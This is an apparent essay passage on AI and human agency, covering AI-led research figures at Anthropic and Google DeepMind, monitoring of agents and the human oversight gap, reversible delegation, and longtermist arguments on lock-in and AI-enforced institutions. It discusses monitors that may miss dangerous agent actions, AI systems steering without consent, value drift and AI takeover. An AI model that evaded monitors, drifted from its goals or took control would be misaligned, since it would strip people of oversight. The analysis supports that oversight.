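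Suppose woodwork and gardening suit someone equally well and would each score 5 on average. On the first try, woodwork happens to score 6 and gardening 4. A system that always recommends the activity with the higher estimate will suggest woodwork again. With more tries, the woodwork estimate falls to about 5, which is still above gardening's 4, so the system may never suggest gardening again. The user can lose a good option this way without being deceived.

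In other simulations, where the AI could influence people's values, it drastically changed their goals even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. One possible reason is that the AI kept pushing in the same direction. If other influences each push a person one unit in a random direction, n pushes will typically move the person about √n units. An AI that always pushes 0.01 units in the same direction will move the person 0.01n units. The two distances are equal when n is 10,000, which takes less than three years at ten conversations a day.

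The results change if the assumptions do:

- If the system sometimes recommends an activity with a lower estimate, it will discover that gardening is just as good. Developers can add this cheaply.
- If family, habit or temperament pulls people back toward their old values, the drift stops. With a pull that undoes 1% of any shift at each step, the AI's push in the example never moves anyone more than about one unit, while random influences typically move them about seven. The pull would be weaker if the person's family were using the same AI.
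- If the AI can lie or apply pressure, people could lose agency faster. The assumption of honesty therefore makes the argument stronger.

The simulations show that agency loss can happen in simple settings. They give much weaker support to the paper's larger claim that systems aligned with human intentions converge on agency loss. Having fewer options is also not always a loss, since people often ask for advice because they want to stop considering bad choices.

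Mitelut and colleagues propose fixed limits on how far AI may influence people's values, and want developers to treat preserving people's agency as a separate goal from giving them what they ask for. They also think AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to judge which actions preserve agency. This remedy is uncomfortable because it delegates another important judgement to the systems whose influence is the problem.

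### How much AI research people still do

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes Anthropic's index. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories. Claude examined how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

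Claude did the rating, so the exact figure may be off, but a slightly generous rater would not turn 1% into 26%. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's October 2026 figures, which show that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. The two companies could be describing similar workplaces despite their very different figures, because people supervise the work that Claude leads, and Google might well count such supervision as steering. Google also counts code changes while the other company counts research tasks, so the difference between their percentages is meaningless.

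DeepMind also reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. By late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design and train its successors, so people could still be making the main decisions.

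METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR also found that AI was mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own (Globaia).

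Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

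### What the figures show about control

The share of work someone does is a poor measure of their control over it. A minister may decide what a law says without writing any of it, while a clerk who approves every payment without reading it has no real control over what gets paid. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They think the important measure is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

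Automation can widen or narrow the gap between how much checking is needed and how much people do. AI agents leave detailed records, can be monitored constantly, and free researchers to check results. But they also produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may stop understanding it. Suppose a team used to make 100 changes a day and reviewed them all. If AI raises the number to 1,000 and the team reviews 300, it checks three times as much work as before but leaves 700 changes a day unread.

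According to Anthropic's monitoring figures, which IT之家 also reports, agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read around 50. The system ranks transcripts by priority, so those 50 may be the right ones to read, but people rely on software to choose them. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely did anything dangerous or that the monitor missed a lot. Testing the monitor with planted examples of dangerous actions would help to determine which.

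People can also keep a small but very important share of the work, such as choosing what to study, though this share may be shrinking too. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in research matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

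The automation figures are more informative about the influence people have because they are needed. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven probably had influence partly because the company could not easily replace them. If AI led most of a laboratory's research, management could ignore a similar protest much more safely, even under the same formal rules.

### Delegation that people can reverse

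Handing a job to AI does little lasting harm to human control if people can take the job back. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, travellers could drive themselves. Individuals sometimes delegate less after delegating more, as users of Claude did in late 2025. Several observations would help show whether an organisation or a country could also take back work it had given to AI.

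| What to observe | Delegation looks reversible if | It looks irreversible if |
|---|---|---|
| A drill without the AI | Staff restore essential work within days | Nobody left knows how to do the work |
| Skill without help | People's error rates hold steady, and new people are training | Errors rise and training has stopped |
| Overrides | People reject some of the AI's decisions, and the rejections take effect | Nobody overrides it, or the work goes ahead anyway |
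| Money | Governments and companies lose income if people withdraw their work or custom | Their income no longer depends on people |
| Rivals | An organisation can go back without losing much, or its rivals go back too | Going back means bankruptcy or defeat |

The drill is the most direct test, but a successful result can become out of date. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who learn from scans that AI has already marked, while their senior colleagues lose practice. Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists and needs 600 to cope if the AI fails. If it stops training new ones and 5% leave each year, it will have about 599 after ten years (1,000 × 0.95¹⁰). If a radiologist also takes ten years to train, the country would have to restart training almost as soon as it stopped. A drill in the fifth year would find 774 radiologists and look like a success, even though it would already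 be too late to train replacements before the number fell below 600.

The effect of rivals is harder to test, because one organisation can't learn from its own drill what would happen if everyone went back together. Trivedi and colleagues warn that a society can tip into an arrangement that nobody likes but is hard or impossible to leave, because infrastructure and habits have grown up around it. Agreements to stop at a known point could prevent this in AI research, provided that point is based on the right measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for laboratories to set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor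 their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the later training by trial and error. A laboratory could therefore stay within a limit based on loss alone while its models became much better at doing its research.

Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures for whole societies, such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. A rise in any of these would show that people were delegating more to AI. To learn whether people could stop, a government would also need to run drills, starting while enough people still knew how to do the work.

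## Whether today's choices can have lasting effects

A country that keeps training radiologists can take work back from AI ten years from now, but its training policy will probably make no difference to anyone in a thousand years. Most choices are like this. Some writers think a few choices about AI will be exceptions, because AI could let people make values and institutions last far longer than any have so far.

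### The Choice Transition

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) describes how the forces needed to explain the world have changed over time. Ten billion years ago, the explanation would have been physics. Ten million years ago, it would have been mostly biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago it would have included culture and the spread of ideas. Each force gave rise to the next without foresight. Even early culture developed largely without foresight. For example, people made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria.

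People plan ahead well only on small and medium scales, as when they design a building or organize a vaccination campaign. Larger efforts, such as writing the US constitution or founding the United Nations, have had some success and many consequences that nobody expected. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that foresight falls short at this scale because people understand little about long-run effects, care more about the near future, and find it hard to act together. As a result, forces that nobody chose still shape much of what happens. For example, many people like to eat meat, and markets turned that preference into factory farms that many find repugnant.

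A Choice Transition would occur if some agent or coalition had enough power, foresight, coordination and concern for the long run to decide which new forces gain influence. That agent or coalition would have to control outside forces well enough to keep its position, and manage forces that arise within it, such as a rebellious faction. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect such a change to be permanent, because an agent or coalition that could foresee its possible successors could allow only the ones it approved of.

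The name can mislead, since most people might get no choice. The chooser could be an immortal dictator, an AI system, a broad coalition, or a democracy whose well-informed citizens make most decisions separately and cooperate to prevent changes that nobody wants.

AI matters to this in six ways:

1. **Foresight.** AI could help people understand the long-run effects of what they do.
2. **Coordination.** AI delegates could negotiate many more agreements than people have time for, and AI inspectors could check them without leaking secrets.
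3. **New choosers.** AI systems could do the steering themselves, alone or combined with people, and with or without human consent.
4. **Concentrated power.** Automation could leave elites with less reason to share power, and a small group could run a large organisation without deputies it can't fully trust.
5. **Fiercer competition.** A company today can afford some scruples, partly because its competitors can't expand instantly and their staff have consciences too. AI-run competitors might have neither limit, which would strengthen the blind forces.
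6. **Speed.** If AI automates research, all of this could happen before people have had time to adapt.

The fourth makes a Choice Transition more likely, because a dictator has fewer people to coordinate, but it makes a good one less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas would prefer a broad coalition to make the transition before any single actor can seize control. They think this is probably not feasible today but may become so.

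Their best guess is that some agent or group will very likely bring about a Choice Transition eventually, but they see ways it could fail to happen. The world might become more complex faster than anyone's foresight improves. People might also find the transition alarming and deliberately avoid it, although that would itself take a good deal of steering. Elias Schmied raises a harder problem in a comment on the essay. Most of the earlier forces were forms of competition, so permanent steering would mean controlling all competition forever, even among the steerers' own ideas. Learning usually involves trying variations and keeping what works, so a civilisation that still wanted to improve at anything would keep some competition going. This is a good reason to doubt that the change would be permanent, but a weaker one to doubt that it could last a very long time.

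### The wash-out objection

Many people who think about the distant future doubt that anyone can influence it except by preventing extinction. They expect the effects of other actions to "wash out". MacAskill defines an action's effects as washed out by a certain time if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to how good things are after that.

Only predictable effects count here. *Visualizations of the significance - persistence - contingency framework* gives the hypothetical example of Oslo paying either for everyone's flu vaccines or for snow sculptures in the parks. The vaccines do more good, but both probably matter only for the winter. Someone saved by a vaccine may have a grandchild who cures a disease or starts a war, so the actual effects could go on for ever, but they cancel out in expectation because nobody can tell in advance whether they will be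 good or bad.

MacAskill replies to the objection in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. He first argues that extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the chance that nobody would replace humanity is 25% (0.5 × 0.5). Preventing extinction is then worth 75% less in the long run than it first appears, assuming the replacements would be as good as humans on average. The two probabilities are little more than guesses, but any substantial chance of a replacement would also make preventing extinction worth substantially less.

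AI takeover is an even clearer problem for the objection. AI systems that overthrew humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the distant future must believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. That is a judgement about how good a civilisation will be in the very long run, which people can't make according to the objection.

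To answer the objection fully, MacAskill needs effects that could easily have failed to happen, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is likely to be. The first condition is path dependence, and he calls the combination "persistent path-dependence". The third condition is much harder to meet than the first two, which people have sometimes met without trying. Hunters killed the last known pair of great auks in 1844, and the species will stay extinct unless someone finds a way to bring it back.

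### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in by what people can predict. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. This definition can include societies whose rulers could change them but never do, even though the term "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape.

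Suppose ten kinds of constitution each have a 10% chance of governing the world in the long run. After a war, two of them have a 49% chance each and the other eight share the remaining 2%. The war was a lock-in event, even though nobody yet knows which of the two will win and the world may still change a great deal. The definition has no sharp boundary because it sets no threshold for how much the uncertainty has to fall, so MacAskill treats lock-in as just a large amount of predictable path dependence.

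Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses "lock-in" more strictly, to mean entering or being drawn toward a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The war in the example would not necessarily meet this definition. The paper judges this kind of lock-in to be at least as likely this century as extinction.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially interested in value lock-in, which happens when the values of all powerful actors narrow to a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to move outside it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think value lock-in essentially requires a Choice Transition, and they expect an effective one to lead to lock-in eventually, perhaps after a long period of reflection.

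### How values and institutions could last

Empires fall and moral views change, which seems to support the sceptics. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. He thinks past change had particular causes that technology could remove, such as the deaths of rulers, successors who wanted different things, and new inventions or foreign rivals that upset rulers' plans.

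**AI-enforced institutions.** Suppose a world government wanted its constitution to last for ever, and had artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could do the work of officials, judges and soldiers. It could:

1. train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal
2. give that AI authority over the police and army, which would also consist of AI systems
3. store copies in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all
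4. restart an original copy from time to time to check that the working systems still had the same goal

The last step would be like reviving James Madison whenever the US Supreme Court disagreed about what the Constitution meant. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution like this could pursue its values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

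One obstacle is that AI systems have to keep learning, and what they learn may change their values. As a safeguard, many copies with slightly different experience could vote on important decisions. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority had drifted would be only about 0.03%. But voting doesn't help if all the copies have the same flaw. Wei Dai, commenting on the paper's summary, imagines a civilisation committed to producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument for a new design of happy being that seems twice as efficient, but the argument exploits a weakness in how all its AIs reason. Copies from storage would be fooled too. The institution could forbid this kind of reasoning, but that would halt progress in philosophy, and Dai doubts that any filter could catch every bad argument. An institution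 might therefore preserve the exact words of its constitution while its AIs stop following their original meaning.

The mechanism also requires alignment that works reliably for a very long time. In 2026 developers could not rely on alignment to hold throughout a hacking test. Finnveden and colleagues expect that enough time and effort could solve the problem. They think that if developers keep building more capable systems without solving it, the likely result is a world run by misaligned AI rather than one that continues much as before.

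**Immortality.** MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar but milder effect. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, replies that living for ever isn't the same as having stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlast all their members, yet their values often change greatly, as do those of individual people. Immortals could also still compete with one another.

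Much social change happens because children don't share all their parents' values. People could end this source of change if they could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of their own children. A dictator could design citizens to approve of him, and would then have no need to spy on them. This kind of change could also end in a free society, if most people wanted the next generation to share their morals. If people had been able to design their successors' values in 1700, many would have passed on their acceptance of slavery.

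**Self-modification.** People may eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot could choose to be permanently certain of a religion, whatever the evidence. People could also choose preferences that include wanting to keep them, such as wanting to obey a certain teacher and to go on wanting that. This partly answers Hanson, because an immortal ruler who feared that their values would change could prevent it. But a reader of MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, expects self-modification to speed up change instead, and expects people who fix their values to lose to those who can still adapt.

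**Less disruption.** That reader's objection assumes that competition continues, but MacAskill's remaining mechanisms would weaken competition. If scientists had discovered nearly everything, new inventions would no longer threaten those in power. Better forecasts would help rulers avoid mistakes, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without a world government, borders could become permanent if defence were much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks defence is more likely than not to have this advantage between star systems, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances in view of the defender. Whoever settled a star system first might then keep it indefinitely.

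Tokugawa Japan is a small-scale example of stability without rivals. Its guns hardly improved for two centuries after one ruler had ended the civil wars, and then Perry's ships arrived. A world government would face no such outside threat, except perhaps from aliens, whom Hanson expects us to meet in roughly a billion years. But the example shows stagnation in weapons, not in values, and Japanese society kept changing in other ways during the peace. MacAskill also accepts that secure borders would not be enough for lock-in, because ideas could still cross them.

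### How ten years could become for ever

A government doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes one that can secure its power for only ten years, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". (The analogy is with medicine that adds more than a year to people's life expectancy every year.)

Whether a government lasts depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. The table starts with an assumed 10% risk in the first decade and shows three ways the risk could change after that.

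| Risk of losing power in each later decade | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 10% divided by the number of the decade (5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) | 59% | 30% |
| Halves every decade (5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on) | 81% | 81% |

In the last row, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power. In the middle row, it is certain to lose power eventually, but that could take longer than humans have existed. In general, a government has some chance of lasting forever only if its future risks add up to a finite total.

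Rulers struggle to keep reducing their risk of losing power. A secret police force, for example, protects a ruler from rebels but may organise a coup. Nearly all the regimes that people have tried to make permanent have ended. MacAskill replies that AGI would remove the need to trust subordinates. If so, a ruler would only have to stay in power until AGI arrived.

People trying to improve the future would benefit from the same shortcut. A law passed in 2027 can have effects for a million years if it affects a later decision that lasts that long, as an early law on the treatment of digital minds might affect a permanent constitution. But the law's influence has to survive until that decision is made. If its influence halved every ten years, a quarter would remain at a lock-in event 20 years later, but only about a thousandth at one a century later. MacAskill's reply to the wash-out objection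 is therefore much stronger if lock-in comes soon. In 2025 he estimated a more than one in three chance that AI would begin to improve itself explosively within ten years.

His most hopeful example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have survived in modified form for more than two centuries. If the United States built superintelligence first and used it to enforce those values, the founders would have shaped the very long-term future. But they could hardly have predicted how, so it is doubtful that this example would meet his third condition.

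### What a third of the variance means

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, and that most of the fall will come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. He doesn't derive either estimate.

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, so it measures how widely the possibilities are spread. Let V be the future's value and H the history of this century. Then:

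Var(V) = E[Var(V|H)] + Var(E[V|H])

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, for someone who knew everything that had happened by 2100. The second is how much the expected value of the future varies across the ways the century could go. MacAskill's estimate is about the second term. By that estimate, if V has a variance of 900, the second term is 300 and the first is 600.

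The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and is in the same units as V, falls only from 30 to about 24.5. By that measure, someone in 2100 would still face more than four-fifths of today's uncertainty.

The estimate also doesn't measure how much of the change people can control. Suppose the average value of the future is 50, and the century ends in one of two equally likely states, after which the expected value is either about 67 or about 33. The second term is then 300, whether human choices or chance determine which state occurs.

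| What decides between the two states | What campaigners can do | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether alignment turns out to be technically possible | Nothing | 0 |
| Whether governments sign a treaty that leads to the better state | Make the treaty 1 percentage point more likely | 0.35 |
| Whether governments sign a treaty that has a 60% chance of being the better option | Make the treaty 1 percentage point more likely | 0.07 |

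In the third row, people in 2100 would know which option had been better, so they would have resolved as much uncertainty as in the other two rows. But campaigners have to act before they know, so they lose four-fifths of the gain.

Some of the 300 might not involve path dependence. If scientists discovered this century that digital minds can suffer, estimates of the future's value would change, but that fact would have been the same whatever anyone did. People can also control things that contribute nothing to the variance. If every government is certain to keep its ban on a terrible weapon, the ban resolves no uncertainty, but any of those governments could still decide to end it.

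MacAskill's figure is therefore a claim about how much is at stake this century. A claim about how much influence people have would also require knowing which events they can affect, by how much, and whether they can tell which changes would be for the better.

### Why a lasting effect may not be a good one

MacAskill supports his first two conditions, path dependence and persistence, with specific mechanisms. He says much less about the third, that people can predict whether a lasting effect makes the future better or worse. His best example of a predictably bad effect is dictatorship, because the people most likely to seize control of the world are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments.

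Other mechanisms could have good or bad effects. People who lived for a thousand years might become much wiser, or they might keep the prejudices of their youth. If star systems went to the highest bidder, the result would depend on who was rich at the time and what they wanted. Such a decision would be more important because it would last forever, but no easier to get right.

The journal article *On the prospects of longtermism* argues that harming others is easier than benefiting them, so the accidental effects of people's actions are more likely to be harmful than beneficial. If this also holds for lock-in, a society that locks itself in by accident will probably do worse than one that plans. That would be a good reason to delay, even for people who disagree about what to lock in.

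The future may also depend less on early choices than MacAskill thinks. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution they could not later change. They add that most people might reach fairly similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough. If both are true, the wash-out objection would be right, because people would tend to correct early mistakes.

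A different complaint, made in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* on the academic blog Crooked Timber, is that MacAskill and his movement claim the right to act as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. This complaint is strongest against people who want to make their own values permanent. It is weaker against people who want to stop anyone from doing so, although they too would be deciding something for everyone who comes later.

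### Making good results last without closing off better ones

Steering succeeds only if its effects last, but a mistake that nobody can undo is dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a very stable institution with badly chosen values could be a catastrophe, but that liberal democracy may need some kind of stability to survive in the long run.

*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the conflict using the example of a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. The government would be somewhat authoritarian and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it (0.99 × 100) and 95 with it, so people should turn it down.

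That result depends on the government being permanent. Suppose it had only a 10% chance of lasting, and people would otherwise dissolve it once they had better defences against the weapons. The expected loss would then be 0.5, leaving an expected value of 99.5, so the government would be worth having. An effective way to end the government would therefore be worth more than the extra safety the government provides.

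Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as writing that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, people should push for open-minded values, but that removing the risk altogether is even better. He also recognises a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

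Hanson thinks this remedy could cause the problem it is meant to prevent. An authority strong enough to limit competition between countries and delay change while humanity reflects could also impose its own values. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under ordinary competition. This is a serious objection to a single world body, but a weaker one to rules that several independent powers enforce on one another.

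A less drastic method is to give new commitments an end date. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A modern precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and opened negotiations on permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements took effect four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

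End dates also put good laws at risk. If a ban on engineered viruses came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 95% chance of passing each time, it would have only about a 60% chance of lasting through ten renewals. End dates make the most sense where people don't yet know what the right rule is. MacAskill's examples are the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space.

People could also extend a pause in AI development a little at a time. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that the leading country stop work on the most advanced AI for a month. Its leaders could then extend the pause if they needed more time, and they would make that decision with better information and AI advice than anyone has now. A month is much easier to agree on than a decade, and the leading country might manage it alone without losing its lead.

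One reader, OscarD, thinks that people who favour rapid progress may oppose even a month's pause if they know it could become a very long one. Another, Jacob Watts, objects to a similar proposal in the essay, for a global convention that would have a month to write a world constitution and could adopt a temporary one for a year before negotiating again. Watts thinks this looks like a gradual slide into lock-in, and it resembles MacAskill's own account of a government that secures ten years and then 20. One safeguard would be to require wider agreement for each extension than for the last, so that it would become harder over time for the people running an arrangement to prolong it on their own.
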